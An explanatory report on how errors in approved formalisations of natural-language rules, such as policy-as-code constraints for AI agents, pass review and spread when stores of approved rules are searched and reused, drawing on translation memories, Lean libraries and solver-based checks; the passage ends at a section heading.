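# Error propagation when AI specifications reuse previously approved formalisations of rules

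## What a stored formalisation is and how it gets reused

Organisations write most of their rules in ordinary language. Statutes, company policies and safety requirements consist largely of *norms*, rules that say what people or systems must, may or may not do. Before a computer can enforce a norm, a person or a program has to translate it into a constraint that software can check. That translation is a *formalisation*. Specialists have long written formalisations by hand. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many of them too, which researchers call *autoformalisation*.

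*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes one such arrangement for an AI agent (a language model that operates software tools) working with medical records. A language model received the agent's instructions, a description of its tools and a synthetic policy of 88 rules, and produced constraints in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies from Amazon Web Services. A separate program, the policy engine, checks the agent's actions against those constraints and blocks any that they forbid. An earlier team had hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules, and the automatic pipeline covered substantially more.

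Formal specifications take a lot of work to write and maintain. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, cite increases of up to 30% in development time, so teams have good reason to keep the specifications they trust. A *store* is a collection of approved pairs, each made up of a norm and its formalisation, that later work can reuse. An *entry* is one of these pairs, together with whatever the store's keepers record about it. *Approval* is the decision, by a person or an automatic check, that others may reuse a pair. VERIFYAI, Beg and colleagues' project at Maynooth University in Ireland, includes the reuse of earlier artefacts among its techniques. The group expects to keep versions of corrected specifications and retrain models on a selection of them, but has not yet built that part.

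### The customer-data rule

Take a company whose privacy policy contains the norm "Staff may not send customer data outside the company without the customer's consent". Its engineers formalise the norm like this:

```
Deny(a)      if  CustomerData(a) and External(recipient(a))
                 and not ConsentRecorded(a)
External(r)  if  the e-mail domain of r is not on the company's list
```

The `Deny` rule blocks an action *a* when the action sends customer data, the recipient is external and the system holds no record of consent. The definition of `External` uses the recipient's e-mail address to determine whether they are an outsider.

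That definition is wrong. The company's privacy policy elsewhere treats contractors as outsiders, but the IT department gives many of them company addresses, so they count as internal under the rule. Nothing blocks an employee from sending them any customer's data without consent. A reviewer who compares the `Deny` rule with the norm will find a condition for every phrase, because the mistake is in the definition that the rule uses.

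*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) formalises a norm closely related to this one. It forbids sending a message to an external recipient if the message contains sensitive data and untrusted input has influenced it. The rule is written in the logic language Datalog and also has one condition per phrase. One of its three conditions is `ExternalSend`.

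Deciding who is external by domain is realistic. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview DLP Blocks Sharing Files with Specific Domains or Users* (2026) describes a preview feature of Microsoft's data-loss-prevention software that blocks file sharing with chosen outsiders. The feature treats every domain outside the organisation's accepted domains as external. Administrators cannot put internal addresses on the block list, so they could not use it to block sharing with a contractor who has an internal address.

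### Faithfulness and approval

A formalisation is *faithful* when it permits and forbids exactly what the norm does, in the context for which its author wrote it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, make the idea precise with a little set notation. Write ⟦η⟧ for the set of behaviours that the user means to allow, and ⟦ψ⟧ for the set that the formula ψ allows. Then ψ is

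- *sound* if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧: it allows nothing unintended;
- *complete* if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧: it allows everything intended.

A correct formalisation is both sound and complete, so it allows exactly the behaviours that the norm allows. Dai and colleagues wrote these definitions for computer programs, where a behaviour is an input paired with an output, but they also fit norms if a behaviour is an action together with its circumstances. The customer-data rule is unsound because it allows the unconsented message to the contractor. It can easily become incomplete too. If the company merges with another firm and nobody adds that firm's domain to the list, the rule will block messages between colleagues that the norm allows.

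No program can test faithfulness directly because, as Dai and colleagues note, only the user knows what ⟦η⟧ contains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets a similar standard for AI agents, requiring the text and the formal policy to agree on authorisation decisions in every state the deployment can reach. It also concludes that natural language is too ambiguous for a direct check. Other papers allow for this ambiguity in their definitions. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) requires a faithful translation but not a single authoritative one, and *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) defines formalisation relative to a chosen criterion of equivalence.

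Whether a formalisation is faithful depends on how someone reads the norm. Two lawyers may disagree over whether a subsidiary is "outside the company", and a rule that blocks messages to the subsidiary is faithful on one reading and unfaithful on the other. If an entry holds only the norm and the formula, later users cannot tell from it which reading the approver had in mind. The entry may also lack a definition from another chapter of the privacy policy, such as the one that makes contractors outsiders. *Context loss* occurs when an entry is stored without the definitions, exceptions or dates on which its formalisation depended.

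Approval has to rely on checks that don't guarantee faithfulness. Mondl and colleagues use a "hard critic", which checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect, and a "soft critic", a language model that checks whether the formal rules match the meaning of the text. Palumbo and colleagues check that every relevant requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements. Commercial services such as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks also have approval steps. The customer-data rule would pass most of these tests because it is well formed, can take effect, and has a condition for each phrase of the norm. Only a judge who asked what "external" means in that company would have grounds to reject it.

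### From one norm to the next

Suppose that a year later the same company builds an AI assistant for customer support, which must not disclose customer records to third parties unless the customer has agreed. The engineers, or a language model working for them, search the store for similar norms and find the customer-data entry near the top. They copy it, change the action from sending to disclosing, and leave `External` alone because it looks like a routine technical detail. An approver sees a light adaptation of a rule that the company has approved and used for a year, and signs it off. Once in service, the assistant is allowed to disclose records to any contractor with a company address without the customer's agreement.

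The new specification contains an *inherited error*, which is an error copied from a reused entry. If the company also saves the new pair, the store holds two entries with the same flaw, and a search for the next similar norm can return both. A store is *contaminated* when it contains wrong entries that later work can retrieve. The remedies fall under *curation*, which means deciding which entries to admit, correct, restrict or remove.

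Parts of this sequence already run automatically in mathematics. *MathForm* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model reads an informal mathematical statement and judges whether it needs outside knowledge. If so, the model sends a few queries to a library, which returns two results per query, including existing formalisations. A second module then writes the new formal statement with those results as input.

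### Translation memories

Translators have worked this way for more than thirty years. A *translation memory* is a database of source segments, each usually a sentence, heading or list item, stored with their earlier human translations. *Measuring Consistency in Translation Memories* (Moorkens, 2012) describes how the program saves each source segment with its translation as a "translation unit" while the translator works. When the same segment appears again, the program proposes the earlier translation. This is an *exact match*, or 100% match. For a segment that only resembles a stored one, it can offer a *fuzzy match*, with a percentage showing how similar the two segments are.

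The idea goes back to 1966, when a committee advising the US government named quality, speed and cost as the crucial problems of translation. The committee did not expect useful machine translation soon and recommended speeding up human translation instead. One of its examples was a terminology bureau at the European Coal and Steel Community, where a computer printed the stored sentences closest in vocabulary to the one being translated. Each query added to the database, so useful matches became more likely as the system was used. Commercial tools followed in the early 1990s. Trados, which became the market leader, released a version in 1992 that filled in exact matches automatically.

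Agencies and their clients adopted translation memory tools to save time and money and to keep wording consistent. Moorkens reports that translators often receive the full rate for new text, part of it for editing fuzzy matches, and little or nothing for reviewing exact matches, which gives them little incentive to check exact matches carefully. Consistency was also harder to achieve than the sellers had suggested. Moorkens found inconsistent terminology, formatting and punctuation in the translations in four commercial memories, two from English to German and two from English to Japanese. Where reuse does make a text consistent, it also repeats any mistakes in the stored translations.

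The parts of a translation memory have close counterparts in a store of formalisations:

| Translation memory | Store of formalisations |
|---|---|
| Source segment | Norm |
| Its translation | Formalisation |
| Translation unit | Entry |
| A translator or reviser accepts the segment | Approval |
| Exact match | The new norm has the same wording as a stored one |
| Fuzzy match | The new norm resembles a stored one |
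| The segment loses its surrounding text | Context loss |

### Where the comparison breaks down

A translation normally has a human reader, who can notice an absurd instruction in a printer manual, guess what the writer meant and perhaps complain. A policy engine executes a formalisation, often with nobody reading it, and cannot infer what the writer meant. Palumbo and colleagues write that if a policy omits a required condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent".

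People notice some errors in executed rules, mainly the ones that get in their way. In field testing, Mondl and colleagues found that overly narrow policies make an agent so much less useful that developers may turn the protection off. The contractor flaw doesn't get in anyone's way because everyone's messages arrive, so the first sign of trouble may be a complaint from a customer or a regulator. Permissive errors like this one can probably survive longer than experience with translation memories suggests.

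A *solver*, a program that searches for values which make a logical formula true, can often prove that two stored formalisations allow exactly the same actions, whereas no program can prove that two German sentences mean the same. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that does this for Cedar policies. Given an old and a new set of policies, it reports whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each set allows something the other forbids.

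In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application has a policy that lets users view and comment on their own photos and on any PNG or JPEG file not marked private. An engineer splits it into three tidier policies: owners may see their photos, anyone may see image files, and nobody may see private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, though it looks equivalent. In Cedar a prohibition overrides a permission, so owners have lost access to their own private photos. When the engineer moves the exception for private files into the policy on image files, the tool proves the new version equivalent to the original.

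A solver could expose the contractor flaw in the same way if it had another version of the rule to compare it with. Suppose a colleague writes a version that checks employment records instead of e-mail domains. Neither version implies the other, because the domain version lets data go to contractors with company addresses, while the employment version lets data go to employees who use outside addresses. Either difference would lead a reviewer to ask what "external" ought to mean. Without the second version, the solver can only compare the flawed rule with rules derived from it, and a proof that they are equivalent shows that the engineers copied the flaw exactly.

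Dai and colleagues use solver comparison to approve formalisations. A language model formalises the same text twice, in two artificial languages whose structures differ too much for it to simply repeat itself, and the system accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. A result will still pass if the model misreads the text in the same way both times. On two sets of programming tasks, the method raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best alternative tested.

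### Three forms of reuse

The simplest form of reuse is *copying*, in which an engineer edits a copy of an entry and files it as a separate text. The copy carries over any errors in the original, and later corrections to the original do not reach it unless someone has recorded where it came from. That record is part of an entry's *provenance*: its source text, author, checks, parent entries and users.

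A stored entry can also serve as an *example for a language model*, which receives one or more old pairs in its instructions and uses them as a guide when writing a new formalisation. *DRIFT* (Zhang, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) describes early retrieval systems for formal mathematics that looked up similar theorems and showed them to the model in this way. It is harder to predict how an error will spread here, because a model that sees the customer-data entry may copy its domain test, replace it with something better, or express the same test in other words. In the last case, a text comparison would not reveal that the new formalisation reused the old test.

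The third form is *building on a shared definition*. The new rule calls the definition of `External` from a common library instead of repeating it. Formal mathematics depends on this. Other work builds on the definitions and theorems in Mathlib, the main library for the proof language Lean. Zhang and colleagues' own method breaks an informal statement into single concepts and fetches the closest library entry for each. It then adds a few theorems that show those entries in use, so it combines shared definitions with examples. The textbook theorems in one of their test sets each require an average of 3.39 items from a collection of more than 243,000.

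Work on program specifications shows similar dependence. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a system that supplied an average of 4.2 library declarations per problem across 3,037 problems. Only 131 problems received none. The system first checks that each declaration exists in the version of the library in use, and 5.4% of those tested did not. A language model then judges whether the declaration is relevant to the problem. Neither check would catch an incorrect declaration that exists in the library and is relevant to the problem.

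A correction to a shared definition applies to every rule that calls it, not just to one copy. If ten rules call the same `External`, the contractor flaw affects all ten, and one repair fixes them all. A bad repair also affects all ten, including rules written to rely on the old meaning.

### Where the evidence comes from

No published study appears to follow an error in a formalised norm through the whole cycle of approval, retrieval, reuse and return to the store. Four neighbouring fields provide evidence on parts of this cycle.

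Translation memories have the longest record, and they share the routine of retrieval, editing and saving. But their errors are in wording, which people read and software does not enforce. Libraries of formal mathematics are like a store of norms in that both hold machine-checkable statements built on common definitions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contrasts formalising a theorem with specifying what a program should do. A theorem already has a statement whose meaning the translation must preserve, whereas a software specification has to capture intended behaviour, and a weak or empty one can pass the verifier without doing so. Formalising a norm is closer to the software case, so success in mathematics is a poor guide to how often formalised norms are faithful.

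The memories of AI agents, which save records of past tasks and retrieve them for new ones, are the closest thing to a store that runs without human approval. These memories usually hold text or past actions, not constraints that an engine enforces. Government benefits software does enforce real norms on people, and US states reuse rules on a large scale by sharing them for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. But programmers have generally written those rules into code themselves, and errors spread through shared systems or modules rather than through a search for similar norms.

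## How errors pass the first approval

An error can spread through a store of formalised rules only after a person or program has approved it. Checks of form alone will not stop it. *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on turning tax law into programs, points out that a program can be well formed and run without trouble but still encode a different rule from the statute.

Researchers have catalogued such errors most thoroughly in mathematics, mainly in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows and the proof establishes the formal statement. Nothing in Lean checks whether that statement matches the textbook problem it formalises. Similarly, a policy engine enforces whatever rule it holds without checking the rule against its source.

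### Kinds of unfaithful formalisation

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI theorem provers. Some of the faults it lists come from how the tests are run or from files becoming outdated. The rest are translation errors, and most of these have a direct counterpart in the formalisation of norms.

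A formalisation can leave out a condition. One exercise in the audit concerns a finite-dimensional vector space, but its Lean version doesn't require the space to be finite-dimensional. If an engineer left `not ConsentRecorded(a)` out of the customer-data rule, the rule would block every message that takes customer data to an outsider, even when the customer had agreed. In a rule that grants permission, a missing condition allows too much. If "Nurses may open the records of patients on their ward" loses its ward condition, nurses can open any patient's record, and they won't complain because the error doesn't block their work.

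Language models also add conditions. *Know Your Limits*, a 2026 paper on legal reasoning, gives the example of a contract clause that obliges each party to return materials on request. The model's formalisation included permissions and further obligations for which the paper found no basis in the clause.

Another fault is the wrong *quantifier scope*, where "every" and "some" apply in the wrong order. Suppose a spreadsheet holds data on many customers and the norm requires consent from each of them:

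```
Right:  for every customer c, there is a form f that records c's consent
Wrong:  there is a form f that, for every customer c, records c's consent
```

The wrong version requires a single form covering all the customers, so it blocks the spreadsheet even if each customer has signed a separate form.

Contradictory assumptions produce a rule that holds trivially. Imagine that an engineer hears about the contractors with company addresses and adds a second rule to stop messages to them:

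```
Deny(a)  if  CustomerData(a) and External(recipient(a))
             and CompanyAddress(recipient(a))
```

`External` still means "has no company address", so no recipient can meet both conditions and the new rule never blocks anything. Anyone reading the list of rules would think the new rule covered contractors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the same fault in a problem about an infinite word that repeats with shortest period *N*. The Lean version assumed that no number below *N* was a period. Zero is below *N*, and every word trivially has period zero, so no word satisfied the assumption and a prover could derive the theorem from the contradiction.

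A formalisation can also use the wrong definition, as the customer-data rule does with `External`. This can happen with library definitions because their names look right. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind repository of research problems in Lean. One problem concerns dividing a group (an algebraic structure) into separate pieces that together cover it. Its first version used Mathlib's `Partition`. For the subgroups in question, that definition requires the pieces to *generate* the group, meaning that combinations of their elements produce all of it, rather than to cover it.

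Some faults come from the conventions of the formal language. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers. A rule that used these numbers to count the days left before a deadline would give zero both for a filing due today and for one five days late. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts translation errors into 28 types, with a separate branch for those involving such conventions.

Simple programs can find some of these faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checkers proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample. But 199 of those cases concern unproved axioms in one collection, and several of the versions are copies of one another, so the totals do not give an error rate.

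The check for contradictory assumptions would work equally well on company rules, and the "hard critic" that Mondl and colleagues built already looks for rules that can never have an effect. A missing condition or a wrong definition causes neither problem, so a checker has to compare the formula with the original text. On 92 problems with known labels, the language model GPT-5.2 found 91% of these errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. An approver who gets about three false alarms for every real one may well stop reading them.

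### Translating back without seeing the norm

A reviewer who has just read "sort a list" expects the formula to describe sorting and may see what they expect. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, try to prevent this by splitting the review between two language models:

1. The first model receives the formal text and any definitions needed to read it, but not the requirement. It writes a plain-English account of what the formal text guarantees.
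2. The second model receives the requirement and that account, but not the formal text. It decides whether the two give the same guarantee and names any difference.

In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the formal contract kept every element except the last. The first model described this behaviour accurately, and the second detected that the contract removed the wrong element.

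Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts were contracts for programs in the language Dafny and mathematical statements in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They or earlier researchers made the faulty pairs by introducing errors into correct ones. About a third of all pairs contain harmless rewrites, so a model can't identify the faulty pairs just by detecting that a text was edited. All 182 faulty Dafny contracts passed Dafny's verifier.

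The main measure is macro recall, the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs rejected. Random guessing would score about 50. The two-step method scored between 87.9 (Lean) and 93.1 (Dafny), compared with 83.0 to 88.9 for a single model given both texts and the same background notes. When the first model was given the requirement, the score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the method rejected fewer of the faulty pairs.

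For a store of approved formalisations, the share of faulty statements caught matters more, because rejecting a good formalisation creates some extra work, while accepting a bad one can let the error spread. Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer faithful pairs. On Lean, the share of faulty statements caught fell from 95.9% with the single model to 88.4%, so more than one in ten got through. The single model also did nearly as well when the researchers used their strongest judge and let it see the formal text too. Many of the planted faults were crude. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty statements simply asserted the opposite of the correct one. Subtle errors in long policies are probably harder to catch.

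Whether the method would catch the contractor flaw depends on what the first model receives. If it received only the `Deny` rule, it would write that the rule blocks customer data from going to external recipients, which matches the norm. Its description would mention e-mail domains if it also received the definition of `External`, but the second model would then need the information that contractors count as outsiders, which is not in the norm.

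An English description can also hide a fault in a formula. In a Java example from *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, a model had to formalise the requirement that an inserted element appears at its position in a list. One candidate crashed when the element was `null`, Java's marker for "no value". Its English description stated that the element at that position equals the inserted one, and the judging model gave it a perfect score. Automatic testing with generated inputs found the crash.

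### Formalising, translating back and formalising again

A solver can take over the final comparison if both sides are formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on real statutes, using 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model formalises the rule.
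2. The model, with no memory of the first step, translates the formula into English.
3. The model formalises that English, again from scratch.
4. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If the two formulas are not equivalent, a model judges which translation went wrong first. The system redoes that translation and everything after it, up to three times. The table shows how many rules ended with two equivalent formulas.

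| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (150) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 (45%) | 128 (85%) |
| Traffic (150) | GPT-5.2 | 92 (61%) | 124 (83%) |
| Wildlife (77) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 (62%) | 66 (86%) |
| Wildlife (76) | GPT-5.2 | 51 (67%) | 60 (79%) |

These percentages measure how often the system is consistent with itself. A repair may change only the English or the second formula, without changing the first formula, which is the one a store would keep. When Claude diagnosed its own translations, it attributed the fault to the last step in more than half the cases.

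Amrollahi and colleagues also used a separate language model to compare each rule with its English back-translation, and counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two as contradictory or unrelated. Across the four rows of the table, equivalence rose from 57% to 83% of rules, while drift fell only from 19% to 18%. Repair evidently made the formulas agree much more often without bringing the English much closer to the statute. The drift measure is noisy, though, because the model was not built for legal text and shared wording is known to skew its results.

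Passing the round-trip test is still some evidence that a rule is faithful. After repair, rules that failed the test had drifted 1.45 to 2.52 times as often as rules that passed, depending on the model and the statute, though about 16% of the passing rules had drifted too. One of the researchers then read 25 of the formalisations without knowing the solver's verdicts, and judged 13 of the 14 passing ones and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four each had a detail wrong. In this small sample, most of the failures were therefore false alarms.

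The round trip cannot catch an omission in the first step. If the first formula drops a condition, the English version and the second formula will lack it too. The customer-data rule would pass for a similar reason. In English, its definition becomes "recipients whose e-mail domain is not on the company's list", which a competent model turns back into the same domain test.

### Comparing several translations

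Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. In the first, a language model formalises the policy, and people can review the result before the company uses it. In the second, language models translate each question and answer into logic three times, and a solver compares the translations. Under the strictest setting, the system approves an answer only if all three translations support the same claim and that claim follows from the policy.

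The three translations are of the answer, not of the policy that a company stores and reuses. To check the policy, a solver looks for contradictory rules, reviewers read the rules in structured English, and users run test questions. If the formalised policy wrongly treats contractors as insiders, three correct translations of an answer about contractors will all lead to the same wrong verdict.

Bayless and colleagues report 99.2% "soundness" on 522 question-and-answer pairs, which produced 1,566 decisions. They define soundness as

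soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 13/1,566.

The denominator includes every rejection, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. This system, which required three translations to agree, approved 176 answers, of which 13 (7.4%) were wrong. The 163 correct approvals gave it a recall of 15.6%, since 1,047 answers should have been approved. With only one translation, it approved 354 answers, of which 22 (6.2%) were wrong. Requiring agreement therefore reduced the number of wrong approvals, but it also roughly halved the total number of approvals and did not make each one more reliable.

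That test used short policies and no human reviewers. A smaller case study with Ryanair's refund policy is closer to the norms in a company's store. Near the start, the policy rules out refunds for anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The automatic formalisation did not connect the two passages, so it produced one rule that denied these passengers a refund and another that granted it.

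Reviewers spent several hours correcting the formalised policy. On 62 test decisions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44. This probably overstates the improvement, because the reviewers had used some of the same tests while making their corrections. They also had to settle questions the policy text did not answer, such as what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

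### What survives expert review

Expert review is the usual way to catch errors that automatic checks miss, and there is some evidence from mathematics of how much it misses. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal by hand. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed every statement in depth. Two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, then audited each file in three rounds.

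The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations, or 22%. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needs, usually a trivial one, such as that a set is not empty. The team corrected all the mistakes before releasing the dataset. Of the 50 statements, 36 had the lowest of five ratings for difficulty of formalisation. The mistakes had passed a review more thorough than most company policies get.

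The Formal Conjectures repository is much larger. Browning and colleagues report that by 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 formalised statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The number of fixes is 14% of the number of statements, but the share of statements that were wrong may be different. A statement can need more than one fix, as the group-theory problem with the wrong `Partition` did, and nobody knows how many wrong statements remain unfixed. The paper *Formal Conjectures* gives a different count of 291 corrected misformalisations in a collection of 7,559 statements, which includes tests and other supporting material.

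An audit of a fixed set of 100 statements from the repository is a better guide to the error rate. It found 14 unfaithful statements, even though human experts review every contribution. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three claimed less than they should. The auditors treat 14 as a minimum.

Of the 291 corrections, 140 were needed because the person or program formalising the problem had misrepresented the text, for example by dropping a condition or using the wrong quantifier. Another 103 came from misunderstandings of how Lean represents numbers and other objects. In 39 cases, about 13%, the source text was incomplete or wrong, so even an accurate translation would have been wrong.

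These percentages come from mathematics and do not carry over to norms. Mathematicians mostly agree on what their terms mean, so a reviewer can usually settle whether a statement is right, which is harder with a norm. Automated provers also regularly try to prove or disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and when one succeeds surprisingly easily, someone rechecks the wording. Companies get no such warning, because nobody tries to prove a privacy rule. On the other hand, most company rules are far simpler than a theorem in the *Annals*. Competent reviewers who work carefully probably also approve a noticeable number of unfaithful formalisations of norms.

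### Agreement and shared misreadings

Several of these checks treat agreement as a sign of correctness. How much it is worth depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose that a model misreads one norm in ten. If a second model misreads norms equally often but independently, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Even if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong, the chance of error once they agree is

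0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2%.

Now suppose that whenever one model misreads a norm, the other makes the same mistake eight times in ten. Both are then wrong 8% of the time and right 88% of the time, and the chance of error once they agree is

0.08 / (0.88 + 0.08) ≈ 8.3%.

The second model has reduced the risk only from 10% to 8.3%.

Language models seem to be closer to the second case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes, and so do more accurate models. Better models therefore make fewer errors, but comparing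 their answers is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

Both studies used questions with a few fixed answers. A formalisation can go wrong in many more ways, so two models may be less likely to make exactly the same mistake. But some misreadings of norms are attractive, and many engineers and models would use e-mail addresses to define "outside the company". Even the two artificial languages that Dai and colleagues use cannot supply a definition that the model never saw.

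Disagreement between formalisations is often more useful to an approver. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law. A solver found the combinations of facts on which any two formalisations gave different results, and a language model turned some of these into short scenarios for a lawyer to read. Formalisations with very similar structures still disagreed on many cases, so a reviewer who compared only their structures would have missed the differences.

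One scenario involved an AI system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. The models split evenly over whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits it, and legal commentators also disagree. A majority vote would have picked an answer by chance and left no sign that the article could be read either way. But comparing models' answers, like the other methods, cannot reveal a misreading that all the models share.

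### What an approval covers

Even a correct approval applies only to one text, read with particular definitions on a particular date. Most of the checks above test a short passage in isolation. Amrollahi and colleagues formalise each section of a statute separately, although statutes often define a term in one section and suspend a duty in another. Amster and colleagues tested single contracts and single theorems, each short enough to read in one sitting. A pass from either method is therefore little evidence that a formalisation correctly handles an exception many pages away.

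The text being formalised may change after approval. When contributors tried to formalise problem 978 on a website of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, they found that its wording lacked several conditions. The problem now includes them, so a formalisation that matched the old wording exactly would no longer be accurate. An update to Mathlib can also change the definitions a formalisation relies on, and so alter what an existing statement means. For this reason, the maintainers of Formal Conjectures publish frozen copies of their problems, each tied to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib.

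An entry marked only "approved" records none of this. Even a link from each condition to the clause it is based on would help only if the entry also identified the policy version.

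## How similar rules are matched, and what the score misses

An error in an approved formalisation stays in one system until someone finds the formalisation and reuses it. Most searches compare the wording of the new norm with that of stored norms and return the closest matches, often with a percentage similarity for each. The percentage measures similarity in wording, which can be very different from similarity between the rules themselves.

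### Counting edited words

A translation memory program splits a new text into segments, usually at full stops and line breaks, and compares each segment with the stored ones. The traditional measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one segment into the other. A common formula converts it into a score:

score = 1 − (edits ÷ number of words in the longer segment)

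Identical segments score 1 and segments with no words in common score 0. The program shows the translator only matches that reach a threshold.

Bulté and Tezcan (2019), in *Neural Fuzzy Repair*, set the threshold at 0.5 and searched about 2.4 million sentence pairs from the European Commission's translation service, whose texts are mostly legal. They found a match for 58.7% of 3,207 test sentences, and 14.0% had a match scoring 0.90 or more, even though they had removed all exact matches.

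Calculating every distance took about an hour for a set of only 20,000 sentences. Picking the 20 candidates that shared the most words with each sentence, and calculating distances only for those, cut the time to 100 seconds and lost very few matches. But a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the original is unlikely to be among the 20.

The customer-data norm, "Staff may not send customer data outside the company without the customer's consent", has 13 words. The table compares it with four norms that another department might write.

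| New norm | Edits | Score | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "written" before "consent" | 1 | 1 − 1/14 = 0.93 | Spoken consent is no longer enough |
| Drops "not" | 1 | 1 − 1/13 = 0.92 | The ban becomes a permission |
| Replaces "without" by "even with" | 2 | 1 − 2/14 = 0.86 | The ban becomes absolute |
| "Client information must stay in-house unless the client agrees" | 12 | 1 − 12/13 = 0.08 | Almost none |

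The paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the stored norm. It could use the stored formalisation almost unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would hide the entry. The other three norms would all retrieve the entry, but they need formalisations different from the stored one. The engineer has to add a condition for the first, because `ConsentRecorded` also accepts a note of a phone call, and delete the consent condition for the third.

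A high score can still be useful, because an engineer who notices "even with" can delete one condition in a few seconds. But someone may misread 0.86 as the share of the work already done, or as the chance that the old formalisation still fits. A low score can prevent an inherited error, since an engineer who never finds the customer-data entry cannot copy its contractor flaw, though they may make the same mistake independently.

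### Comparing embeddings

Newer systems search with *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with related content tend to get similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two norms, their similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because "client" and "customer" occur in similar contexts, this kind of search can find paraphrases that edit distance misses.

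Embeddings are poor at registering small words that reverse a meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about research grants that differed only by the words "very well" and had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined software checks that compare an instruction with a rewritten version and accept the rewrite if their cosine similarity exceeds a fixed cutoff. One check already in use, with a cutoff of 0.60, accepted all 15 faithful rewrites and all 56 that changed the meaning. One of the 56 turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The check's scores were least informative when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed, and both changes matter a great deal in norms.

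This happens partly because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully in new ones. In Frias's test sets, typical reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%.

When Frias compared pairs with equally high overlap, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Some embeddings therefore reflect the difference in meaning, but in ordinary text changes in wording affect the score much more. The test sets had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, and all came from a single project.

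Training the network to notice reversals makes it worse at search. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) added training examples in which a negation, a swap of roles or a change of position altered the meaning. Sensitivity to such changes improved only partly, and a standard measure of search quality fell by 8–9% on three small models and by 40% on a larger one.

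Ralev and colleagues recommend using embeddings only to collect candidates, and a second model to compare each candidate with the query word by word. The second model needs to be trained for this. A popular method for re-ranking search results improved the ranking but still scored reversed sentences as nearly identical. These experiments used general text, but a search for norms would have the same problem, because words such as "not", "unless" and "only" often determine what a norm forbids.

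### What people do with a close match

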